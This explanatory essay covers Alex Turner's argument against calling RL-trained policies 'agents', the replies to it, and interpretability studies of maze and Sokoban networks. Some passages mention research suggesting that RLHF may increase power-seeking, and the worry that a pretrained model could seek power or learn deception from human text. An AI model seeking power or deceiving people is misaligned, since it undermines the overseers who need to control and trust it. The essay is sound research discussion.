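# Alex Turner's argument against calling reinforcement-learning policies "agents"

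## Turner's argument and the terms it turns on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by giving its behaviour numerical scores and using them to adjust its parameters. Researchers usually call the trained system an "agent". In June 2023 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), argued on the forum LessWrong that they should call it a "policy" instead. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner (2023) held that "agent" suggests planning and goals, which nobody should assume a trained system has before checking.

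Turner's argument is about neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an observation, such as a video game screen or a string of text, and computes a number for each possible output. A sampling rule then turns these numbers into probabilities and draws one output. Turner calls the network the "policy network". The policy is the mapping from observations to output probabilities that the network and the sampling rule compute together. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of output $a$ given observation $s$. A developer can therefore change the policy without changing the weights, for example by telling the system to always pick the most likely word.

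RL adjusts the weights in a loop. The policy acts, some procedure scores the result (the field calls the score "reward"), and an algorithm makes the outputs that preceded high scores more likely. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy gradient methods, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $R$ for the score and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the probability of the output that the network gave. A high score means a big step in that direction, and a negative score means a step away from it. PPO, a later and widely used method, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

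Language models such as GPT-4 go through pretraining before any RL. The network predicts the next word of existing text, and the text supplies the right answer. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning?* explains that self-supervised learning, which includes pretraining, checks a model against labels derived from the data, while RL has no such ground truth. But the two methods' individual updates are similar. If $a$ is the word that actually comes next and $R$ is 1, the formula above is the basic pretraining update.

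Turner wrote his doctorate on RL theory and says that throughout it he accepted that RL tends to create agents and supervised learning does not. *Alex Turner*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, credits him with a set of theorems on power-seeking and with co-formulating shard theory, an account of how values form. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over a Pentagon deal that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance.

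### A mouse in a corridor

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two words. A simulated mouse starts in one of five cells in a corridor, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and moves one cell left or right each turn. The observation is a pair of numbers, the mouse's cell and the cheese's cell. During training the cheese is always in cell 5, and a trial scores 1 if the mouse reaches it within four moves.

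One controller that earns a perfect score is a lookup table with four rows, one for each cell where the mouse can start. Every row contains the action "go right", and the table doesn't use the cheese's position. Another perfect controller is a short search program that finds the cheese, simulates sequences of up to four moves, and makes the first move of the shortest sequence that ends on the cheese. From cell 3, the program finds "right, right", so it moves the mouse right, as the table does. The two controllers give the same output on every observation in training, so they earn the same score, and an observer can't tell from the training record which one is running.

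If the cheese is moved to cell 1 and the mouse starts in cell 3, the table sends the mouse right twice, to cell 5, which is empty. The search program finds "left, left", and the mouse reaches the cheese.

Both controllers are policies, since each maps observations to probabilities of moves (here always 0 or 1). Only the search program is "agentic" in Turner's sense, because it plans towards a goal that it represents internally. Someone who watched the training would have no evidence of which controller RL had produced, so they could not tell whether it was an agent pursuing cheese.

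Moving the cheese gives some evidence about the computation inside, but not proof. There are twenty ways to put the mouse and the cheese in different cells, and a table with a row for each would get the mouse to the cheese every time without any search. Such a table is practical for a corridor but not for chess, where it would need about $35^{100}$ entries, according to Russell and Norvig (1995) in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The richer the task, the harder it is to explain competence in unfamiliar situations by stored answers alone. A network might still achieve that competence with many rules of thumb, which is why Turner's criterion concerns the computation and not the behaviour.

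### The argument of 2023

Turner thinks agentic systems account for most of the risk of human extinction from AI, so he wants to know which training procedures produce them. For someone asking that question, he writes, calling the trained system an "agent" at the outset is like "a detective randomly calling one of the suspects 'criminal.'" The word "policy" describes what the system does and leaves open how it does it. The term is already standard in RL, so nobody would have to learn a new one.

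Turner gives the example of a policy that runs a heuristic search three steps deep to increase the number of diamonds it predicts will be present. He is happy to call that computation agentic, but only once somebody has found out that the policy works this way. He counts planning, goal-directedness and situational awareness (roughly, a system's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in) as agentic cognition, but he sets no threshold for any of them. The diamond search easily qualifies, but a network that looks one step ahead in some positions and reacts without looking ahead in the rest would be much harder to classify.

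Turner then asks whether RL or pretraining is more likely to produce internal planning in the same architecture, say a 48-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models). He says that in early 2022 he might have answered "RL", and he asks what would justify that answer. He wants to know why PPO's updates should add up to machinery for planning when pretraining on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, does not.

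Turner thinks people say "RL" because the field uses the word "agent", which it adopted for reasons unrelated to the question. Citing Russell and Norvig's first edition, he points out that researchers were using the word by 1995, before deep learning. They therefore hadn't chosen it by studying which algorithms lead deep networks to plan.

If the history is right, the name "agent" is no evidence that RL produces agentic cognition. This point is sound, and it is most of what Turner needs. He also makes a psychological claim, that people believe RL makes agents *because of* the name. The history does not establish this, since people might believe it because RL systems play Go and steer robots. Turner's evidence is mainly his own experience, as he reports that he is still trying to undo conclusions he drew from the terminology.

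Turner applies his argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from people's judgements of a language model's answers. He argues that whether RLHF makes a model more agentic is an empirical question, and that pointing out that PPO is an RL algorithm doesn't settle it. Even if RLHF does have this effect, he thinks his readers have probably become more confident of it than their evidence justifies.

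Turner advises researchers to say "policy" unless they have a specific reason to think the policy is agentic, and to start at once without waiting for anyone else. He added the second part in the comments under his Alignment Forum post, after a reader objected to the effort of changing a field's vocabulary. Turner replied that a researcher who switches alone thinks more clearly in private and needs no coordination. He had done so for about a month and reported no trouble being understood. One person's experience over a month is weak evidence for the benefit he claims, but trying the change also takes little effort. An appendix proposes similar replacements for "reward" and "optimal policy".

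### Does RL produce agentic cognition anyway?

A badly chosen name can still turn out to be accurate, and Turner goes through five reasons to think that this one might be.

1. People use RL for video games and robotics, tasks that seem to call for autonomous action, and they use it because it works. Turner calls this weak evidence.
2. RL can reinforce behaviour that no human could have demonstrated, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. He finds this "not strong" either. Had a demonstration been possible, supervised training could have used it, so RL may only be supplying a training signal in more situations.
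3. Many practical RL algorithms are on-policy, meaning that what the policy does now affects the data it trains on next. A policy might in this way build on its own tendencies over time. Turner again says "not strong", and describes his thoughts on the matter as vague.
4. A paper titled *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* presents evidence that RLHF increases power-seeking, among other things. Turner had only skimmed it and says he might end up persuaded.
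5. Humans and other animals appear to learn by something akin to RL, and some humans are agentic some of the time. He counts this as "some evidence".

Only the paper on model-written evaluations measures trained language models, and it is the item Turner had looked into least. The on-policy point deserves more attention than he gives it, because it bears most directly on his own question about PPO and pretraining. If the two updates have nearly the same form, any difference in their results has to come largely from where the outputs come from and how the scores weight them. Pretraining uses text that other people wrote beforehand, whereas in on-policy RL the policy's own behaviour shapes its later training data. For example, a mouse that drifts right early on will gather most of its later experience at the right-hand end of the corridor, and the next updates will build on that. Turner leaves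 open whether such a loop favours planning over habit.

The premise of the argument from brains, that brains use RL, is well supported. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their standard textbook on RL, call it the form of machine learning closest to how humans and other animals learn. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, describes a well-known theory that brief bursts of the neurotransmitter dopamine signal a reward-prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal expected and what it now has reason to expect. Temporal-difference learning, the algorithm Turner mentions in this argument, corrects its estimates with the same kind of error. Sutton says the theory has explained a wide range of puzzling results. But it concerns how animals learn to *value* situations. In Sutton's scheme, planning also needs a model that predicts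 what will happen next, and the dopamine findings do not show that reward built that model. The step from "brains use RL" to "RL is what makes people plan" is therefore still a guess, and Turner says that his estimate of RL's role in the brain is also a guess.

Taking the five together, he leans towards the view that RL combines abilities from pretraining into goal-directed behavior. He does not regard this as a "slam-dunk", and he does not think RL is much more dangerous than other ways of computing weight updates. He also asks readers to keep these guesses strictly separate from his main point. They can be separated because calling a policy an "agent" before examining the evidence is a mistake even if the policy turns out to be one.

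Turner also warns researchers who drop the idea that RL creates agents not to conclude that a model trained without RL is harmless. He writes that a future model could seek power after pretraining alone, whatever earlier researchers called their systems. His example was a "base" GPT-5, which did not exist when he wrote.

### What the textbooks call an agent

The only source Turner names for his history, Russell and Norvig's textbook, supports his date but does not use "agent" quite as he says. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They divide it into two parts, writing "agent = architecture + program". The program is a function that implements the mapping from percepts to actions, and the architecture is the computing device that runs the program and connects it to the sensors and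 effectors. By that definition, "agent" refers to the whole system, and the nearest thing to Turner's policy is the mapping inside it. In a more recent textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023, *Agents and Environments*) similarly divide an agent into a body and a controller.

Russell and Norvig do not keep to their own equation. They call a calculator's square-root function "a very simple agent" and name the lookup program in their pseudocode TABLE-DRIVEN-AGENT. So Turner can find bare programs loosely called "agents" in 1995. But the chapter covers AI systems of every sort, including medical diagnosis programs and refinery controllers, and is not especially concerned with what RL produces.

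Russell and Norvig also claim very little when they call something an agent. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents, and even a clock can count as one. They add in a footnote that an agent need not represent its goals internally, since the goals only describe the standard by which the designer will judge it. Both controllers in the corridor would therefore qualify, but Russell and Norvig would call them different kinds of agent. A "reflex" agent follows fixed rules, while a "goal-based" agent considers where its actions will lead. In their example of an automated taxi, the reflex taxi's rules for when to turn serve a single destination, and the designer must replace them all to send it anywhere else, whereas the goal-based taxi only needs the new address. The book Turner cites therefore already contains the distinction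 he wants, but as one between two kinds of agent. The broad definition helps his argument, because if a clock can be an agent, calling a system one is not evidence that it plans. It also means that a reader who remembers the definition is unlikely to be misled by the word.

Sutton and Barto define the "agent" in RL as "the learner and decision maker" in their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. There they also define a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of selecting each possible action, which is Turner's definition almost word for word. In their *Introduction*, they call the policy the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour, and note that it may be just a lookup table or may involve a search. Their use of "policy" is therefore as neutral as Turner says. Their "agent" also learns, so a network whose weights no longer change does not fit the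 description well.

They explain in a footnote that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their terms are meaningful to a wider audience. This is the best support that the textbooks give Turner, since they chose the terms to suit readers and not because of any finding about the results of training.

Sutton and Barto also write that all RL agents "have explicit goals", which in context is a stipulation. The goal is to maximise reward, and they place the computation of reward outside the agent, as part of the task. The lookup-table mouse has an explicit goal in this sense too. As a statement about trained networks, the sentence would be the assumption Turner objects to, and a newcomer who read it on its own could easily take it for a discovery.

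In a 2022 paper, Sutton, one of the field's founders, considers several names for the thing that makes decisions. He prefers "agent" to "decision maker" because it "connotes autonomy and purposiveness", which is the connotation that worries Turner. Sutton wanted vocabulary that psychologists, economists and engineers could share, and he doesn't claim that one kind of weight update yields more planning than another. Turner's "no deep reason" still holds if it means no reason based on such a difference. "Policy" can have misleading connotations too. Sutton's "reactive policy" is a fast mapping from situation to action, and planning is a separate process that revises it. Someone who learned the word from him might associate "policy" with reflex and so underestimate a network that plans internally.

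Some RL researchers have since complained that the field neglected the concept of an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list a focus on modelling environments instead of agents as one of the field's implicit assumptions. Their complaint fits Turner's suspicion that the word "agent" went largely unexamined, but their remedy is the opposite of his, since they want RL to become the scientific study of agents.

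OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a primer for beginners, may help explain how "agent," a name for the whole system, came to be used for the trained network. It describes the policy as essentially the agent's brain and says that people often use the two words interchangeably. Its example is "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence uses the noun Turner recommends but still attributes to the network a goal that nobody has looked for.

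## Replies about what the word agent should name

The LessWrong readers who disputed Turner's advice mostly accepted his premise that training a network with RL does not guarantee that it will plan or have goals. They disagreed with him, and with each other, about what to call the trained network.

### Correcting the word instead of replacing it

One commenter leaned towards keeping the textbook term. People who know that "agent" has misleading associations can either avoid the word or keep reminding each other which associations don't apply, and the commenter thought neither option was great. But changing a widely used term seemed to this commenter to have a very big downside, while reminders are a normal part of technical conversation. A researcher can say that an RL agent need not plan ahead and is often better thought of as a bundle of reactions to particular situations, and colleagues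 will understand. Reminders also reach the people who are confused, because the reminders contain the word that confused them.

Turner answers that a researcher can switch terms alone and at once, without having to coordinate with others. But switching alone mainly helps the person who does it. A newcomer who learns RL from papers about "agents" gains little from a colleague's private vocabulary. Another commenter had just come from a meeting between a deep-learning lab and AI safety researchers in Oxford, where a PhD student had made the error Turner describes, assuming that a system needs RL to be agentic. The commenter thought the terminology might be to blame but wasn't sure, and several people in the room were able to clear up the mistake in conversation.

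Another reader suggested instead renaming the systems that really have agency "wanters", a word that anyone would roughly understand. People would still have to find out which systems are wanters, and Turner thinks they skip that step.

The commenter who wanted to keep "agent" also doubted that "policy" was any clearer, and gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero takes a board position and outputs a move, so the whole program computes a policy by Turner's definition. But it chooses the move using a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and relies partly on a neural network already called the "policy network". The search can choose a different move from the one the network ranks highest, so "policy" would name two different mappings in one program.

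One respondent cited Sutton and Barto's textbook, which allows a policy to involve a search. On that reading, AlphaZero's network and search together are one policy, and the network alone is another, "reactive" policy. They then looked through the AlphaZero paper, found no use of "policy" for the combination, and concluded that the broad usage might be rarer than they had assumed.

Turner's main advice is easy to apply to AlphaZero as a whole. Its programmers wrote the search themselves, so they have the specific reason he asks for before calling the program an agent. The network is a harder case, because knowing the program's design isn't enough to tell whether the network itself looks ahead.

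### Functions and running systems

Max H, another commenter, thought calling a policy an agent was worse than misleading because it was a "type error", a programmer's term for using one kind of thing where only another kind makes sense, such as dividing a number by a word. A policy is a function, and a function does nothing until something runs it. To get a system that acts, a developer has to sample from the network repeatedly, feed it observations, and connect its outputs to a simulated game or a robot's motors. Only this running system, the "embodiment" of the policy, could be an agent.

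Somebody pointed out that on this usage a sleeping agent isn't an agent. Max H replied that a sleeping person is still a running system, with senses that can wake them, whereas an advanced AI's source code is only a description until a computer executes it.

This distinction is close to Russell and Norvig's division between an agent and the program inside it, and it leads Max H to the same practice as Turner for a different reason. Max H guessed that RL researchers adopted the word "agent" because treating a running system as an agent whose insides are unknown often predicts its behaviour well. In the corridor example, such predictions succeed throughout training even if a lookup table is moving the mouse. In 2023 Max H doubted that any current network did much planning, but he didn't assume this would last, so he favoured dropping "agent" early. Turner found the distinction interesting but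 wasn't sure it was worth making. He considered calling the running system a "trained system" or an "embodiment", but neither name felt quite right to him.

The distinction exposes some loose wording in Turner's argument. The corridor's twenty-row table and its search program give the same output for every observation, so they are the same policy by his definition, but only the search program plans. Strictly, then, "agentic" must describe how a particular network computes a policy, not the policy itself. Turner often writes this way, as when he refers to a policy "computed using internal planning", so the loose wording does his argument little harm. But "policy" is neutral partly because it leaves out how the outputs are computed, which is what he wants to study.

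A commenter told Max H that running a policy isn't enough to make an agent either, proposed that agency means choosing actions by conditioning on the future, and linked a paper in support. Max H agreed, having meant to claim only that a function by itself can't be an agent. The comment doesn't name the paper, but the reading order it recommends matches the section headings of *Discovering Agents* by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022).

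### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

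Their worked example is also a mouse. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

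and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and the mouse has a way to learn this, for instance over many repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. It will do the same if $q$ stays at 0.9 and the ice gets so bad that $p$ falls to 0.25.

Further experiments can reveal what the mouse is after. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use such interventions in an algorithm that labels which variables are decisions and which are goals, and they prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, which few trained networks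 are likely to do.

By this definition, what RL researchers usually call an agent generally isn't one. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the policy doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt. Similarly, RL would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

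Turner's criterion and this one can give opposite answers. Suppose someone reverses the controls in the corridor, so that "right" moves the mouse left. The search program keeps simulating moves with its old model and takes the mouse away from the cheese. It fails the adaptation test, but Turner would still call it agentic because it plans towards a goal. The RL process that produced the four-row table would pass, because if it ran again with the controls reversed, it would fill every row with "go left". Yet the table it produces does no planning. Pretraining seems to pass too, since a network trained under a different scoring rule would learn to make different predictions. If so, Turner can't use the definition to work out whether RL or pretraining is more likely to produce a network that plans.

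A review of *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* on LessWrong, where users assess older posts each year and then vote on them, came to a similar conclusion about training. (The post finished around 150th among those from 2023.) The reviewer wrote that Turner "has a valid point, but he takes it too far", and complained that he never discusses in any detail what an agent is. The review offers two definitions:

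- **Algorithmic:** an agent learns models of its environment, uses them to make plans towards a goal, and carries out the plans.
- **Axiomatic:** an agent effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, which means that it has to do well in a large variety of environments.

The algorithmic definition depends on how a system works internally, and the reviewer thinks an RL algorithm fits it fairly well if training is included. The algorithm learns about the environment, the policy it produces is the plan, and deployment is the execution. The fit is best for model-based RL, in which the algorithm explicitly learns to predict what will happen. Model-free algorithms such as REINFORCE might learn a model implicitly, but the reviewer finds that less clear. The fit is also better when learning continues during use than when training stops before deployment, as it does in many current systems.

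The axiomatic definition depends only on performance, and it too fits a system that keeps learning better than a trained policy. Such a system can adjust to a new environment, while a policy trained in one environment may be useless in another. The learning system can still fail, for example if conditions change too much or if its learning algorithm can't represent its environment. The reviewer concluded that the relation between RL and agency is more direct than Turner implies.

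Turner and the reviewer disagree less than they seem to. Turner asks whether the network that remains after training is an agent, and the reviewer agrees that it may not be. If the danger comes from a deployed model with fixed weights, then knowing that its training process was an agent isn't enough to predict how the model will behave. The reviewer's point is a stronger objection to readers who think Turner showed that RL has no special connection with agency.

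The reviewer also proposed that whether the fixed policy is an agent under the algorithmic definition depends on whether it can do RL "in context", that is, learn from its recent experience without any change to its weights. The reviewer thought the answer far from obvious. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on systems that solve new tasks with fixed parameters by taking in extra context, such as a record of their own past observations and actions. A mouse controlled by such a network could try "right", see from the record that it had moved left, and reverse its choices. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for, so someone has to test the particular network, much as Turner recommends for planning.

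### An entrenched word

One commenter called Turner's proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight". The commenter argued that "RL agent" is an established technical term, and that alignment researchers who use "agent" in another sense shouldn't correct a neighbouring field's usage. The commenter compared such a correction to telling biologists not to say "matrix" because real matrices are arrays of numbers.

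The commenter also gave a case where replacing "agent" with "policy" doesn't work. In multi-agent RL, several agents act in the same environment, and identical agents may share one policy. Two mice that follow the same lookup table are two agents with one policy, so a researcher who made the replacement could no longer say how many mice there were.

Turner replied that he was asking individual readers to switch terms, not demanding that the RL field do so. He wished the field would switch, but agreed that pushing for it would fail. His reply does not solve the multi-agent problem, because a single researcher who switches will face it too. Max H's distinction solves it by letting the researcher speak of two running copies of one policy. "Agent" is a convenient name for each copy and can be used this way without suggesting anything about how the network computes its moves.

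The commenter's claim that the word is a technical term is weaker than it sounds, because RL has no agreed account of what an agent is. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask for standard mathematical models of an environment and of an agent. The Markov decision process serves as the first, describing a task by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. They find no clear answer for the second. Q-learning, a popular algorithm, is one way to build an agent but doesn't define what agents have in common. Abel and colleagues also object that the field treats learning as a search that stops once it has found a solution, and they want more work on agents that keep adapting. Their list of research to build on includes the definition by Kenton and colleagues.

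Software developers have given the word another meaning. The programmer Simon Willison describes AI agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model. A program gives the model a task, the model outputs a request for an action such as running a search or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result for the next round. This agent is a running system of the kind Max H had in mind. The definition doesn't mention training, so a model with only pretraining would qualify if it worked in such a loop. The goal can be part of the user's instructions. Counting these agents is also awkward. In May 2026 Willison quoted Boris Mann, who called the phrase "11 AI agents" meaningless and compared it to having 11 spreadsheets or browser tabs.

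The new meaning of "agent" still overlaps with the old one. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, argue that AI agents face exactly the problem RL formulates, in which a system receives observations and feedback and takes actions with delayed consequences. They conclude that RL researchers have studied many of these agents' safety problems for decades. This overlap is a good reason to use RL's results, but it is an overlap in the task and doesn't establish whether the model plans.

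Some recent writing draws the contrast that Turner distrusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) describes all leading language models as "RL agents" whose training keeps them close to a "base policy", a model that only predicts. It calls the model a "policy" before RL and an "agent" after, though both map text to probabilities for the next word. The paper is about the penalty that keeps the two close, and its argument does not depend on these terms. A reader who already believed that RL creates agents could easily take the wording as confirmation. Turner had warned that the habit would be hard to break, and he still wrote of "a trained agent" himself in a December 2025 post.

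## Whether reinforcement learning produces goal-directed policies

Some of Turner's readers accepted his wording but thought he underrated the difference between RL and pretraining. One commenter thought sparse reward made RL more likely to produce internal goals.

In traditional RL, the score gives little information about any single action. A mouse that makes four moves in the corridor gets one number at the end, while a language model that predicts a 1,000-word passage gets a correction for every word. The commenter argued that such a distant target gives training "more room to roam". To score at all, a policy often has to learn steps that help only later, and an internal representation of a goal would make that easier. Pretraining is more constraining, because a learned value that has effects beyond its narrow use will make some other prediction worse, and the next updates will correct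 it.

The argument from sparse reward is the kind Turner asked for, since it depends on the training signal and not on what the field calls its systems. But sparse reward allows habits as well as goals. In the corridor example, the four-row table gets the maximum score under a sparse reward without planning. Sparse reward should favour planning mainly when the task varies too much for stored reactions to cover it. The argument is also weaker for RL tasks that give a score at every step.

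Another commenter brought up direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that people don't usually count as RL. DPO takes existing pairs of answers, one of which somebody preferred, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In theory DPO and RLHF have the same ideal endpoint,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to $\pi_0$. The commenter would therefore be surprised if DPO didn't shape agency much as RLHF does, which would mean that RL isn't uniquely suited to producing agents. This was a prediction and not a measurement, and two networks can compute the same policy in different ways. Somebody else replied that DPO becomes much like RL if developers repeat it on fresh answers from the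 model. If training on its own outputs is what pushes a model to plan, a single round of DPO on other people's answers should do less of it.

A third reader argued that a model learns agentic behaviour during pretraining, before any RL begins, because pretraining teaches it to imitate the people who produce text, and people plan, deceive and seek power. This argument supports Turner's warning that a model with only pretraining isn't automatically safe. It also gives researchers some reason to suspect agentic cognition in any large language model, however developers trained it.

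### Shard theory

Turner's doubts fit shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, at first as an account of human values. His 2023 post never mentions the theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile activating a person's reward system. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts. An Alignment Forum page, *Shard Theory*, applies the same idea to artificial networks. When a computation steers behaviour and reward follows, training makes that computation more likely to activate again on similar inputs.

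Suppose a mouse reaches a fork in a maze, where one path leads to cheese and the other to the top-right corner. During training the cheese was always near that corner, so RL has strengthened both an influence towards cheese and an influence towards the corner. The corner influence always adds 2 points to its path. The cheese influence adds $6/d$ points to the other path, where $d$ is the distance to the cheese in squares. The policy converts points into probabilities in the way that is standard for neural networks:

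$$P(\text{cheese path}) = \frac{e^{6/d}}{e^{6/d} + e^{2}}$$

When the cheese is two squares away, the path to it has 3 points and the mouse takes it 73% of the time. At six squares, the path has 1 point and the mouse takes it 27% of the time. An observer would report an agent that wants cheese after watching only the short-distance trials, but one that wants the corner after watching only the long-distance trials.

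Under shard theory, calling a policy "an agent with a goal" seems premature because the phrase assumes a single goal that applies everywhere. But Turner's advice on wording doesn't depend on shard theory. A researcher who expects RL to produce planners with a single goal can still say "policy" until they have found the planning. Shard theory also allows policies to plan, since a shard that seeks cheese could itself run a search.

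One critic objected that almost any policy can be cut into fragments, including the policy of a perfectly rational planner. The critic took the substantive claim to be that different shards care about different things, and said this didn't match their own inner experience. The invented mouse is weak evidence for the same reason that fragments are, because a planner with one utility function covering cheese, the corner and the effort of walking could also prefer nearby cheese and skip distant cheese. To tell a mouse driven by shards from such a planner, an experimenter needs a factor that affects the mouse's choices but that the planner would ignore.

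### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner supervised, looked for such a factor in a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained with PPO. The network received an image of a maze and controlled a mouse, earning 10 points when the mouse reached the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes passed it by on the way to the top-right corner, and sometimes reached neither.

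The team analysed about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the two destinations. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would get the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the team accounted for the number of steps. A planner that counts steps should ignore this distance, because cheese just behind a wall can still be a long walk away.

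Turner had proposed checking for this effect before the project began, so it is the study's best behavioural evidence for shard theory, though not fully secure. The effect mostly held across more than a dozen networks with different training regions, but in a second set of 10,000 runs the straight-line distance failed to improve some of the predictions. The team reported this under its earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). In the post itself, the team also warned against describing the network as just a "cheese shard" plus a "top-right corner shard", since its behaviour was richer.

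About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. In eleven of them, the high values tracked the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues tested these channels by replacing their values with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it did so in 11%, so the channels affected behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

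The team could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a high value. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. The team measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per move, so at 0.7 a mouse would follow a ten-move path without deviating about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour. For the largest mazes, a team member guessed that edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network had other cheese-seeking circuits the team hadn't found.

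A commenter asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the mouse's "motivation", when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally tracks the cheese, and that any motivation must reduce to mechanical parts of this kind. Another defence was that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivations reduce to such parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter system with complicated plans. Turner agreed that such control wasn't very practical for advanced AI, and said he was more interested in how training forms motivations.

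The objection is a good one, and some of the team's own results support it. When, as the mouse moved, they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese made to the network's activity, the mouse often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect on cheese-seeking, which makes sense if the mouse could already see the cheese perfectly well. Redirecting a policy also doesn't show that it plans, because a false cheese position would redirect the corridor's twenty-row lookup table too. The study is therefore better evidence that the network's behaviour depends on context than that it meets Turner's standard for agentic cognition.

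A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. In a test maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. That looks more like a habit from training than a plan for reaching the gem.

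This network used the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activity, rather than separate channels for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the mouse go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. Such edits can push activations outside their normal range, so they may not work the way the network's own target selection does. Most of the results also come from a single saved version of one network. Even so, they suggest that we can't generally expect a network to have a separate set of channels for each goal.

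### Planning inside trained networks

The clearest case of RL producing agentic cognition in Turner's sense comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed against a wall may be impossible to retrieve, so players who don't think ahead can get stuck. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a 1.28-million-parameter network that learned the game through model-free RL, without a built-in search procedure.

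The network often moved the player around in circles before touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points for each step. The circling gave it more time to compute. When the researchers showed it the starting position several times before letting it move, it solved more levels. They also found channels in the network that represented the route the player or a box would take. Other parts of the network extended a route square by square and added turns near walls, which requires some knowledge of how the game works. Competing directions suppressed one another until only one remained. If a route ran into a wall, negative values spread backwards along the route and erased it. When the researchers removed those values, the network ignored the wall.

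The Sokoban network builds candidate plans, revises them and selects among them, which goes well beyond competent behaviour. However, the team says it found only "sort of" a value function for making the selection. By Turner's own rule, a researcher who knows these results has a specific reason to call the policy agentic. The results don't show that RL is more likely than other training to produce planning, which was his question. The architecture may also matter, because the Sokoban network is recurrent and can carry an unfinished plan from one step to the next, while the maze network had no memory.

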